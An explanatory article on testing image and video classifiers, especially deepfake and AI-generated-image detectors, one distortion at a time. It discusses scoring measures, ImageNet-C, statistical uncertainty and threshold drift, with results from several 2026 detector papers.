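# Testing the robustness of image and video classifiers one distortion at a time

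## How a single-factor distortion test works

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a label, such as "cat", "pneumonia" or "generated by AI". A video classifier does the same for a clip, often by scoring a number of frames and combining the results. Developers measure a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of correctly labeled items that were not used in training. Test sets tend to be cleaner than the images and videos a classifier receives after release. Social media platforms compress and shrink uploads, phone cameras add noise in dim rooms, and users brighten and filter pictures before sharing them. These changes leave the correct label the same but alter the pixel values, which are the classifier's only input.

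A distortion is a change that alters the pixels but not the correct label. Most distortions have a strength setting, called the severity level. The JPEG photo format, for example, saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality number up to 100 controls how much. Quality 95 is hard to tell from the original, while quality 30 leaves visible blocks. One distortion at one severity level is called a condition. A single-factor distortion test applies each condition to a separate, complete copy of the test set and compares the classifier's score on that copy with its score on the untouched original, called the clean baseline.

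The method works for any classifier. Much of the recent work on it concerns detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether an image or video is authentic or was made or manipulated by AI. Most of the examples below come from that work.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

A detector usually returns a number for each item, higher for "more likely fake". To get a decision, someone chooses a threshold, commonly 0.5, and calls everything above it fake. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions. It misleads when one class outnumbers the other. On a set with four fakes for every real item, a program that calls everything fake is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on real items and the accuracy on fakes, so the same program gets 50%. *HEDGE* (2026), a paper on a detector built from several models, reports 98.7% on real images and 87.8% on fakes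 from a heavily degraded test set, a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. Some competing detectors were right on over 90% of the real images in that set but almost none of the fakes, so their balanced accuracy was near the 50% expected from random guessing.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. At 100%, every fake outscores every real item. A value of 50% is chance, and below 50% the detector tends to score real items higher than fakes. The curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real items wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. Many papers write AUC as a fraction, such as 0.93 instead of 93%.

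### The procedure

Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) set out the procedure for deepfakes, which are faces altered or swapped with deep learning, in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*. Their 2024 journal version, published under the same title, extends the experiments from three detectors to four.

Researchers first train the detector on its ordinary training set, without any of the test distortions. They then make one copy of the whole test set for each condition and apply a single distortion at a single strength to each copy. For still images, the distortions include JPEG compression at qualities from 95 down to 30, Gaussian noise (random variation added to every pixel) at strengths from 5 to 50, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and shrinking followed by enlargement to the original size. The same trained detector scores the untouched test set and every distorted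 copy, producing one AUC for each.

What remains is subtraction. For distortion *k* at severity level *s*, the drop is

$$D(k,s) = M(\text{clean}) - M(k,s)$$

where *M* is whatever measure the tester has chosen, computed once on the clean test set and once on the copy. A positive *D* is a loss. Negative values do occur, and they deserve suspicion for reasons that come up below. Lu and Ebrahimi print the scores themselves next to a column headed "Unaltered" and leave the subtraction to the reader. They also average the scores over all conditions and within each category, such as compression or noise. Since every subtraction starts from the same baseline, the average drop is simply the baseline minus the average score, though how one averages matters a good deal for the result.

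*RED* (2026), which proposes a new image detector, includes a small test of this kind. It reports mean average precision over 18 image generators. Like AUC, this measure depends only on how the detector ranks the images. The detector scores 98.0% on clean images, 96.5% after JPEG compression at quality 50, 95.7% after light noise, 95.3% after shrinking and re-enlarging, and 92.4% after light blur. The four drops are 1.5, 2.3, 2.7 and 5.6 points, with a mean of 3.0. The mean alone does not show that blur lowers the score by almost twice the average amount, or that a rival detector with a lower overall average did better on blurred images (95.4%).

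The rule about training data keeps the drop interpretable. A detector trained on noisy images will lose less performance on a noisy copy, so its small drop partly reflects the overlap between training and test data, not just general robustness. Testers who want to know whether training on distorted images helps can train a second detector that way and test both on the same copies. Lu and Ebrahimi also do this, and report the two cases separately in their tables.

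Storing a full copy of the test set for each distortion takes up a lot of space. *GlobalForge* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 13 conditions, one of them clean and seven with a single operation. It contains 95,589 images, or 7,353 per condition if all are the same size. Video needs much more space. Lu and Ebrahimi avoid storing copies by using a software tool that distorts each item as the program loads it, with the severity level as a parameter. Only the original test set is stored, and each condition is another pass over it with a different setting. This requires repeated processing, but the test's calculations stay the same.

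### Why each condition gets a full copy

*Impact of Video Processing Operations in Deepfake Detection* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023), a companion study of video, applies each operation to an entire copy of the test set "to avoid randomness in the results". Some deepfake competitions have instead distorted a random selection of items and scored everything together, which can save effort. Lu and Ebrahimi object that no standard exists for how many items to distort or how strongly, so the outcome depends partly on the organisers' choices and partly on luck.

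There is a further problem, and invented numbers make it plain. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 95% on clean images, 55% on noisy ones, and 93% under each of four other operations. A single-factor test returns drops of 40, 2, 2, 2 and 2 points, and nobody could miss the noise. Now take a mixed test set in which 30% of the items are distorted, with the five operations equally likely. The average accuracy on the distorted items is (55 + 4 × 93) / 5 = 85.4%, and the total is

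$$0.7 \times 95 + 0.3 \times 85.4 = 92.1$$

The score has fallen by 2.9 points. Noise accounts for 2.4 of them, but you can't tell that from the total. A classifier that lost 9.6 points under each of the five operations would also score 92.1%, and its developers would need to fix something quite different. The size of the fall also depends on what share of the items the organisers choose to distort. It would be about 1 point at 10% and almost 6 at 60%.

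When a test set mixes distortions, it helps to record which operation each item received and score the groups separately, but the groups are small. In a mixed set of 1,000 images, only about 60 would be noisy. An accuracy of 55% measured on 60 images has a standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) of 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 points on a full copy of 1,000 noisy images. The noisy images would also be different images from the blurred ones. If the noisy group happened to contain more of the hard cases, organisers couldn't separate the effect of noise from the difficulty of the images.

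### What has to stay the same

The subtraction isolates the effect of the distortion only if nothing else differs between the clean and distorted tests. The model's weights stay the same as long as it isn't retrained between copies, but preprocessing (the resizing and cropping done before the image reaches the model) is harder to keep the same.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, varied one implementation choice at a time on 800 real and 700 generated images. One of their detectors compresses an image with the autoencoder of an image generator, rebuilds it, and measures how much the result differs from the original, because generated images tend to be reconstructed more accurately. They ran it once on images resized to 512 pixels on the short side and once on crops at the original resolution. With no distortion applied, the AUC for fakes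 from one generator, BigGAN, was 0.911 with resizing and 0.528 without it. With another version of the same detector, JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762 with resizing but lowered it from 0.735 to 0.693 without it. If the preprocessing changed between the clean run and the distorted run, the difference in AUC would mostly reflect the preprocessing rather than the distortion.

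The rise to 0.762 is one of the suspicious negative drops, since compression should not make fakes easier to detect. It was partly caused by the file formats. The real images in this test set were already JPEGs, while the fakes were lossless PNGs, so the test compressed the real images again but the fakes for the first time. When Zhou and Wang saved all the images as JPEGs of quality 95 before running the test, the rise shrank from 0.022 to 0.011, and what remained came almost entirely from BigGAN's fakes. The clean baselines changed by at most 0.010, so checking the baseline alone would not have revealed the problem.

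*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a collection in which the real images inspected all used one JPEG quantisation table (the list of numbers that sets how coarsely JPEG rounds off detail) and the generated ones all used another. A program could separate the two classes by reading only the file headers. The paper acknowledges that how much of one detector's AUC of 0.9961 depends on compression history is unknown. A distortion that re-encodes every file also removes this shortcut, so a large drop in performance may partly reflect its loss. It seems wise to give all files the same encoding before making the distorted copies.

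The clean and distorted copies of the test set must also contain the same items. If a face-finding program fails on some blurred frames and the test leaves them out, the blurred copy contains fewer and probably easier items than the clean one. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of generated chest X-rays under 13 processing conditions. They kept every attempted image in the denominator and counted processing failures as a separate outcome.

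Random operations need a fixed seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" values. With the same seed, two detectors receive the same noise, and a second run reproduces the first. Without a fixed seed, software that distorts items as it loads them may draw new noise on each pass. If the measure depends on a threshold, testers should set it on separate data before the test and not change it afterwards. Keeping the threshold fixed has large consequences, which a later section covers.

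### Telling a real drop from chance

A test set is a sample. Another thousand images would have given somewhat different scores, so a drop of 2 points may be due to chance. But the clean and distorted copies contain the same items, which makes small drops easier to establish than if each set contained different items.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean and 930 after they are blurred. If the clean and blurred images were two unrelated sets, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy (the range of true differences compatible with the data) would run from roughly −0.1 to 4.1 points, which includes zero. But they are the same images, so the calculation can use the number of answers that changed. If 25 images went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the other 970 contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty, and the interval narrows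 to about 0.9 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero. If 70 went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 2 points, but the interval would again include zero. Published tables seldom give the number of changed answers, and without it or the scores for each image, a reader cannot do this calculation.

For AUC, DeLong's method estimates uncertainty from the scores of individual items and can compare two AUCs obtained on the same items. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which evaluates one detection system, uses it for confidence intervals and for paired tests between versions of the system. The same calculation can compare one detector's AUCs on two copies of a test set.

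Both calculations assume that the items are independent, and video breaks the assumption. Lu and Ebrahimi take 32 frames from each test video. Those frames have the same face, lighting and camera, and if blur hides the traces of manipulation in one of them it will probably hide them in the rest. A hundred videos then provide 3,200 frames but nowhere near 3,200 separate pieces of evidence. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number as

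$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

with *n* frames in all, *m* frames per video, and *ρ* the correlation between frames of the same video in the quantity of interest, here the change from clean to distorted. With *ρ* = 0.5, an assumed value, the 3,200 frames are worth about 194. An analyst who treated them as independent would report a confidence interval four times too narrow.

The remedy is to resample whole videos. The analyst draws videos at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a video is drawn, all its clean and distorted frames are included. The analyst computes *D* on the new set, repeats the process a couple of thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Shahriyar and colleagues do this for still images, using 2,000 resamples and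 keeping all the processed versions of each X-ray together. For video, the frames have to be grouped by video, and if the fakes in a test set were made from its own real videos, there is a good case for keeping each original and its fakes in one group.

Such an interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. It doesn't account for the possibility that training the same network again might produce a different drop. Testing more conditions also makes it more likely that at least one interval will exclude zero by chance. If a test had 20 conditions and none did any harm, on average one of the 20 intervals would still exclude zero.

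### When AUC holds and accuracy collapses

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A distortion that moves all the scores by the same amount leaves the order as it was, and the AUC with it, even if every score ends up on the same side of the threshold. In this invented example with four real images and four fakes, some distortion lowers each score by 0.30:

| | Clean | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
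| Scores of real images | 0.42, 0.46, 0.48, 0.56 | 0.12, 0.16, 0.18, 0.26 |
| Scores of fakes | 0.54, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.38, 0.44 |
| AUC | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Balanced accuracy at threshold 0.5 | 87.5% | 50% |

The fake image scores higher than the real one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, both before and after the distortion, so the AUC does not drop. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the detector now classifies every image as real. Moving the threshold to 0.2 would restore the balanced accuracy to 87.5%.

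Real detectors show milder versions of this. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, report both AUC and accuracy for an existing detector, B-Free. Shrinking the images to half size and enlarging them again lowered its AUC only from 98.7% to 98.0%, but its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.4%. Over all eight of their conditions, the average drop was 2.3 points in AUC and 7.6 points in accuracy. This kind of gap can exist before anyone adds a distortion. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying detectors, one detector has an AUC of 0.81 but catches only 12% of the fakes, because almost all its scores, for both real and generated images, lie below the threshold.

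A drop in accuracy can have two causes, which call for different repairs. The distortion may have shifted scores across the threshold, or it may have mixed the real and fake scores together so that no threshold separates them well. Shahriyar and colleagues distinguish these causes by scoring each condition twice, first with a threshold set to flag 5% of unprocessed genuine X-rays, then with one reset on genuine X-rays that have gone through the same processing. Any accuracy that the second threshold recovers had been lost to threshold drift, and the rest of the drop is a loss of ranking. They found both effects. For one set of generated X-rays, JPEG compression lowered the AUC from 0.987 to 0.841, a loss of ranking that no change of threshold can undo.

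The share of the accuracy drop caused by drift varies a lot from detector to detector. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors, changing only the threshold, using about 100 labelled images from the test data. At the default threshold, JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered CNNSpot's accuracy by 7.7 points (70.8% to 63.2%). With adjusted thresholds the drop was 0.8 points (78.2% to 77.4%), so nearly all of the original drop came from drift. Another detector, LGrad, fell from 77.5% to 50.0% at the default threshold and still fell from 79.6% to 56.3% with adjustment, so the damage was mostly to the ranking. *LAION-Mobile* (2026), a test on smartphone photographs, also points out that adjusting the threshold cannot restore performance once the two groups of scores overlap.

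Which measure to prefer depends on what the detector is for. Someone who sorts images by suspicion and inspects the top of the pile needs a good ranking. A platform that blocks uploads automatically uses a threshold, which it usually cannot adjust for each image because it does not know how the image has been processed. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared a test set in its original file formats with a uniformly re-encoded version and concluded that a threshold tuned on one does not carry over unchanged to the other. For the platform, the drop at a fixed threshold is therefore the more realistic figure, and the drop after recalibration is a best case. Lu and Ebrahimi's precursor to their framework, *A New Approach to Improve Learning-based Deepfake Detection in Realistic Conditions* (2022), computed both accuracy and AUC but reported only AUC, as do the later papers. Their published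 drops therefore measure losses of ranking. The losses at a fixed threshold could be larger, but readers cannot determine them from the tables.

### Distorting only one class

The standard procedure distorts real and fake items alike, which suits a platform that compresses every upload. It fits less well where people process fakes on purpose. Lu and Ebrahimi mention forgers who add faint noise to get past a detector, a motive that doesn't apply to authentic photographs.

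If only the fakes in the table above go through the distortion, their scores become 0.24, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.44, while the real images keep their clean scores of 0.42 to 0.56. A fake then outscores a real image in only one of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 6.3%. The same distortion caused no drop in the symmetric test. If only the real images go through it, the AUC rises to 100%. A distortion that raised scores would instead lower the AUC in that case and turn heavily processed real images into false alarms.

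Testing this takes almost no extra work, because the detector has already scored both the clean and the distorted copies of the test set. The tester combines the scores of the clean real items with those of the distorted fakes and recomputes the measure, then does the same with the distorted real items and the clean fakes.

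## Single-factor tests on still images

Tests of this kind began with ordinary object recognition. In 2016 Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam measured how well image classifiers performed under noise, blur and changes in contrast. They later found that people did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, even when the networks had received extra training on those distortions. Other groups chose their own distortions and strengths, which made results hard to compare and let researchers pick tests that a favoured model passed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provided a fixed test set that anyone could download.

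### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "toucan" and "pelican". For years it was the main yardstick for image classifiers. ImageNet-C consists of distorted copies of its validation images, which networks do not see in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the distortions corruptions and use 15 of them:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the uneven arrival of light at the sensor), impulse noise (stray pixels of extreme colour) |
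| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to severe, for a total of 75 conditions. Corruptions with a random element, such as fog, vary from image to image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a network handles distortions it was not trained on, so they discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so. A network can easily learn one distortion without becoming robust in general. In earlier work they cite, training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning models, one per category: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

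The scoring starts from the error rate, the share of images that a network labels wrongly. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of network *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The Corruption Error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the reference:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

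The mean of the 15 Corruption Errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for difficulty, since fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. It also gives more weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. If AlexNet gets 60% of the images wrong under one corruption and 90% under another, a one-point drop in a classifier's error rate lowers its Corruption Error by 1.7 points in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

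A network that makes few mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on distorted ones too, so a good mCE may reflect general accuracy more than robustness. The relative version subtracts the clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

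Each term in brackets is the drop *D* from the previous section, measured in accuracy.

A network can improve on mCE while getting worse on relative mCE. ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, has a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE of 76.7% is clearly better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0% is slightly worse. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of images wrong under a hypothetical corruption. A Corruption Error of 76.7% then means that ResNet-50 gets 61.4% wrong, so its lead over AlexNet is 18.6 points, slightly less than its 19.6-point lead on clean images. AlexNet's error has risen by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by 37.5, which gives a relative Corruption Error of 103%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from results like these that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the gain in mCE.

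The relative score somewhat penalises accurate networks, because their accuracy can fall further. A corruption that made every image unrecognisable would reduce AlexNet's accuracy by about 56 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 76, giving ResNet-50 a relative Corruption Error of about 135% even though both networks had failed completely. The harshest severity levels probably push the score in this direction, so the 105.0% is weak evidence that ResNet-50 is less robust than AlexNet, and better evidence that three years of progress on clean images had brought no special resistance to corruption.

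Some other networks in the same paper did better. ResNeXt-50's clean error of 22.9% is almost the same as ResNet-50's, but its relative mCE is 88.6%, and the larger ResNeXt-101's is 80.1%. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4%. Adding images repainted in artistic styles to ResNet-50's training set also lowered its mCE, from 76.7% to 69.3%. All these networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the famous finding describes image classifiers of that period, not current ones.

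An mCE can also hide a weakness that shows up in the separate Corruption Errors. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, has an mCE of 104.4%, which suggests that it is only slightly worse than AlexNet. Its Corruption Error is 97% for fog and for brightness but 134% for JPEG compression, which matters to anyone who plans to run it on compressed uploads.

ImageNet-C is not strictly a single-factor test, because Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. They acknowledge that an image with added Gaussian noise therefore has some compression damage too. Each of the 75 conditions applies two operations, and the JPEG conditions compress the image twice. The published Corruption Errors combine both effects, so they cannot be used to measure either one alone.

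Light JPEG compression may not affect every corruption equally. JPEG discards fine detail, so it may remove some pixel noise as well as adding damage of its own. A tester can measure the effect by recreating the corruptions with the published code and scoring the network on each image before and after compression. A simpler method is to save the clean images at the same JPEG setting and use them as the baseline, but this corrects only for the part of the effect that all corruptions share.

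### Deepfaked faces

Lu and Ebrahimi applied the same approach to deepfake detectors. Their image experiments use two datasets of face videos. FaceForensics++ has 1,000 authentic videos and 4,000 fakes made with four manipulation methods. It comes uncompressed ("raw") and in two versions compressed with the common video format H.264, one lightly (C23) and one more heavily (C40). Celeb-DFv2 has 590 authentic videos of celebrities and 5,639 fakes. Lu and Ebrahimi took single frames from the videos, cropped them to the face and resized them to 300 by 300 pixels.

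They tested two detectors on these frames. XceptionNet is a general-purpose image network retrained to recognise fakes. CapsuleNet combines an ordinary image network with a "capsule network", a design that needs fewer parameters. They trained a separate version of each detector on each of four training sets: raw frames, C23 frames, all three quality levels together ("full"), and Celeb-DFv2. Whatever the training data, they applied the distortions to uncompressed FaceForensics++ test frames.

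Besides the distortions listed in the previous section, they applied compression by neural networks and a second kind of noise, modelled on real noisy pictures. For brightness they used gamma correction, a nonlinear adjustment. They also tried combinations of operations, which a later section takes up. This is a selection of the AUC scores, in percent:

| Detector and training data | Clean | JPEG 95 | JPEG 30 | Noise 5 | Blur 3 | Shrunk ×4 | Overall average |
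|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, raw | 99.56 | 76.77 | 54.20 | 50.12 | 68.76 | 68.60 | 60.08 |
| XceptionNet, C23 | 98.64 | 98.01 | 82.77 | 71.35 | 95.38 | 92.55 | 74.97 |
| XceptionNet, full | 99.02 | 99.00 | 87.86 | 59.00 | 96.36 | 93.47 | 75.50 |
| XceptionNet, Celeb-DFv2 | 99.73 | 99.78 | 97.76 | 94.85 | 98.77 | 96.01 | 86.49 |
| CapsuleNet, raw | 99.20 | 97.91 | 59.60 | 61.80 | 67.19 | 67.48 | 65.41 |
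| CapsuleNet, C23 | 96.32 | 95.09 | 74.91 | 84.51 | 85.21 | 79.33 | 73.41 |
| CapsuleNet, full | 94.52 | 94.95 | 84.50 | 89.03 | 85.72 | 84.65 | 75.01 |
| CapsuleNet, Celeb-DFv2 | 99.14 | 99.32 | 93.07 | 95.24 | 99.01 | 89.22 | 86.58 |

XceptionNet trained on raw frames is nearly perfect on clean images. Even JPEG compression at quality 95 lowers its score by 23 points. The mildest noise tested, with a standard deviation of 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, reduces it to chance, and its scores at strengths 10 and 30 are 51.00 and 50.36. Finding the point where this detector starts to fail would require weaker noise.

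The same detector withstands a moderate gamma correction of 0.75, which leaves its AUC at 98.66. Only an extreme correction of 0.1 lowers it to 54.66. Gamma correction changes brightness smoothly, so it preserves much of the pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels, which compression and noise disturb. The scores therefore suggest that XceptionNet had learned to recognise fakes by very fine traces, but they don't prove it, because the test measures the loss in performance without identifying the features the detector used.

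On clean frames, the raw-trained CapsuleNet scores 99.20 and XceptionNet 99.56. At JPEG quality 95, CapsuleNet leads by 21 points. At quality 30, its lead shrinks to 5.4 points (59.60 against 54.20), so a test at that setting alone would have made the two detectors look similarly poor.

Training on compressed frames makes XceptionNet much more robust to several distortions. When it is trained on C23 frames instead of raw ones, it loses less than a point at JPEG quality 95. The change in training also improves its scores under operations it was not trained on, from 68.76 to 95.38 under light blur and from 68.60 to 92.55 after fourfold shrinking. All these operations remove fine detail, so a detector that has learned to work without it under one of them may be better prepared for the others. Noise, which adds fine detail, is still a problem, and XceptionNet scores 71.35 under the mildest noise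 and only 55.84 at strength 10.

The improvement comes with slightly lower performance on clean images. Lu and Ebrahimi report a drop of 0.5 to 1%, which fits their XceptionNet results. But for CapsuleNet, their table shows larger drops of 2.9 points with C23 training and 4.7 with all three quality levels. A platform that received mostly high-quality files might reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth the loss.

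Some scores are odd. XceptionNet does worse under mild noise after training on all quality levels (59.00) than after training on C23 alone (71.35), while CapsuleNet does better (89.03 against 84.51). Under one form of neural compression, the C23-trained CapsuleNet scores 56.96 at high quality and 81.57 at low quality, the opposite of the expected order. The table gives one score per condition and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Gaps of 20 points or more that recur across conditions are probably real, but a single surprising score is weak evidence.

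The results depend heavily on the data. In the Celeb-DFv2 rows, the same two architectures lose only 4 or 5 points under mild noise and none under JPEG compression at quality 95. One likely reason is that the celebrity footage came from the internet and was already compressed, so the models never had the finest traces to learn from. The faces and manipulation methods also differ between the datasets, and Lu and Ebrahimi did not test these explanations separately. Any description of XceptionNet as "sensitive to mild noise" should therefore name the data it was trained and tested on.

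Lu and Ebrahimi also compared how JPEG and two neural compression methods affected two detectors trained on uncompressed frames. One neural method, bmshj, brought both detectors close to chance at every quality setting. The other, HiFiC, did less harm than JPEG even when it made the files very small. Knowing that a compression method is neural is therefore not enough to predict how much it will harm detection.

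### Detectors of AI-generated images in 2026

XceptionNet and CapsuleNet entered deepfake detection around 2019, and their scores should not stand for current detectors. Much recent work concerns images that a generator has produced in full, as opposed to altered faces. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a September paper, introduces a detector called CuRe and tests it against four others on AIGIBench, a benchmark of generated and real images. The test varies JPEG quality, size or blur while leaving the other two at their clean settings. Each figure below is the balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 subsets of the benchmark, with the detectors' decision rules fixed throughout:

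| Condition | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.70 | 73.40 | 85.00 | 91.30 | 92.80 |
| JPEG 90 | 72.19 | 72.00 | 82.00 | 89.14 | 93.09 |
| JPEG 70 | 73.22 | 71.09 | 77.23 | 85.78 | 92.74 |
| JPEG 50 | 70.64 | 67.73 | 74.17 | 81.87 | 91.72 |
| JPEG 30 | 64.78 | 64.71 | 70.53 | 74.68 | 90.43 |
| Resized to 0.5× | 71.20 | 63.08 | 75.42 | 92.65 | 92.22 |
| Resized to 1.5× | 71.47 | 68.30 | 86.87 | 85.70 | 92.85 |
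| Blur 0.5 | 71.30 | 77.95 | 84.44 | 91.92 | 91.98 |
| Blur 2.0 | 74.48 | 63.89 | 70.01 | 84.45 | 90.35 |

The paper's compression test starts at "quality 100", which evidently means no added compression, because each of the five detectors scores the same there as on clean images.

GAPL trails CuRe by 1.5 points on clean images but by almost 16 at JPEG quality 30. CuRe loses only 2.4 points over the whole range of compression. It scores highest in 9 of the 12 distorted conditions, and GAPL leads in the other three.

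Ranking the remaining detectors by the size of their drops would be misleading, because balanced accuracy has a floor of about 50% and the detectors start at different distances from it. From clean to quality 30, DRCT loses the fewest points of the four, 8.7, but it starts only 23.4 points above the floor. UnivFD loses 9.9 points, DDA 14.5 and GAPL 16.6. As a share of each detector's initial distance from chance, the losses are nearly equal: 37% for DRCT, 40% for UnivFD and GAPL, and 41% for DDA. CuRe loses 6%. The relative mCE has a similar problem, since a classifier that starts low has less to lose.

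Resizing affects DDA and GAPL in opposite ways. Halving the image size lowers DDA by almost 10 points and raises GAPL slightly, while enlarging the image by half raises DDA by 1.9 points and lowers GAPL by 5.6. If a test only shrank images, GAPL would appear immune to resizing. DRCT gains 4.6 points under the lightest blur but falls well below its clean accuracy as the blur increases. A little blur may shift its output scores to a better position relative to the threshold. Checking this would require the AUC, but the paper reports only balanced accuracy for these conditions.

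CuRe's developers designed the comparison around their own detector, which they trained on generated images saved as JPEGs to match the real ones. They retrained UnivFD in the same way but used the published versions of DRCT, DDA and GAPL. Because the detectors were not all trained the same way, the results cannot show how much of CuRe's stability comes from its new method. The test also leaves out noise, which did the most damage to XceptionNet.

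*HEDGE* reports even flatter curves. It tests its detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images from HiRes-50K, a high-resolution collection that the detector was not trained on. The tests apply JPEG compression down to quality 40, resizing from half to double size, and blur up to a strength of 2.0. HEDGE's balanced accuracy stayed above 97.9% throughout. Another recent detector, MIRROR, fell from 94.6% to 89.6% under the strongest compression and to 88.4% under the strongest blur. DDA fell from about 84% to 76.1% under the same compression and to 75.2% under the same blur.

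HEDGE's training partly explains its flat curve. All five of its component models were trained on images with random distortions of seven types, including JPEG compression and blur. By the standard of ImageNet-C, the test therefore does not measure how well HEDGE handles unfamiliar distortions. This limitation matters less to a platform that expects ordinary compression and blur, where training a detector on both is good practice, than to anyone who wants to know about an unusual filter or a new file format. On competition images with several random distortions at once, which a later section covers, HEDGE's AUC was 90.9%, compared with 99.0% on clean ones.

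Three other detectors in the HEDGE test, PatchCraft, NPR and Effort, also have flat curves, but near 50%. They could not tell real from generated images in this collection even before any distortion, so distortion could hardly lower their scores. A graph showing only the drops would make them look as robust as HEDGE.

Current detectors can still lose a lot of performance when a study does include noise. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their detector, MDMF, with the earlier F-ConV on generated versions of ImageNet pictures. As the distortions grew stronger, MDMF's AUC fell by 4.3 points under JPEG compression, 14.4 under blur and 13.9 under noise. F-ConV lost 5.3, 18.6 and 19.2 points. Testing compression alone would therefore greatly understate how vulnerable both detectors are to blur and noise. However, the distortions' severity scales have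 no common unit, so this ordering applies to the strengths that Zhang and colleagues chose.

The most extreme recent result comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*. They collected 12,095 images full of text, such as receipts, tables, posters and screenshots. About half were real, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generated the rest. Four of the five specialised detectors they tested caught fewer than 17% of the generated images. The fifth, NPR, caught 81% and wrongly flagged only 3% of the real images. NPR looks for the relationships between neighbouring pixels that generators leave when they enlarge an image internally.

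Wang and colleagues then tested NPR under three distortions, one at a time. Blur made almost no difference. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels moderately lowered the share of fakes it detected. JPEG compression at quality 65, which leaves text readable, cut that share to nearly zero in all six image categories, though it was already close to zero for tables. They measured only decisions at a threshold of 0.5, so the result does not show whether compression destroyed NPR's ranking of fakes above real images or pushed the fakes' scores below the threshold.

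The distortion that hurts NPR most varies between tests. HEDGE reprints results from the MIRROR paper in which NPR had an average balanced accuracy of 65.6% over five benchmarks. JPEG compression at quality 90 left it at 65.1%, but shrinking the images by a tenth lowered it to 46.2%. This is nearly the opposite of the TextRich result. Quality 90 is much milder than quality 65, and the images come from different generators, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but neither could have been predicted from the other.

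### When the file format gives away the answer

In TextRich, every generated image is a PNG, a format that preserves each pixel exactly, while some of the real images, including the posters and screenshots, are JPEGs. NPR may therefore have collapsed because compression erased the traces of generation, as Wang and colleagues believe, or because it removed a difference in compression history that had helped NPR tell real images from generated ones. Changing the file extension would not remove that difference, because JPEG compression leaves faint 8-by-8 blocks in the pixels.

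The problem is common because researchers take real images from existing photo collections, which usually hold JPEGs, but save generated images in a lossless format. A detector trained on such data can learn to treat a lack of JPEG compression as a sign that an image is fake, and it may then classify fakes as real once a tester compresses them.

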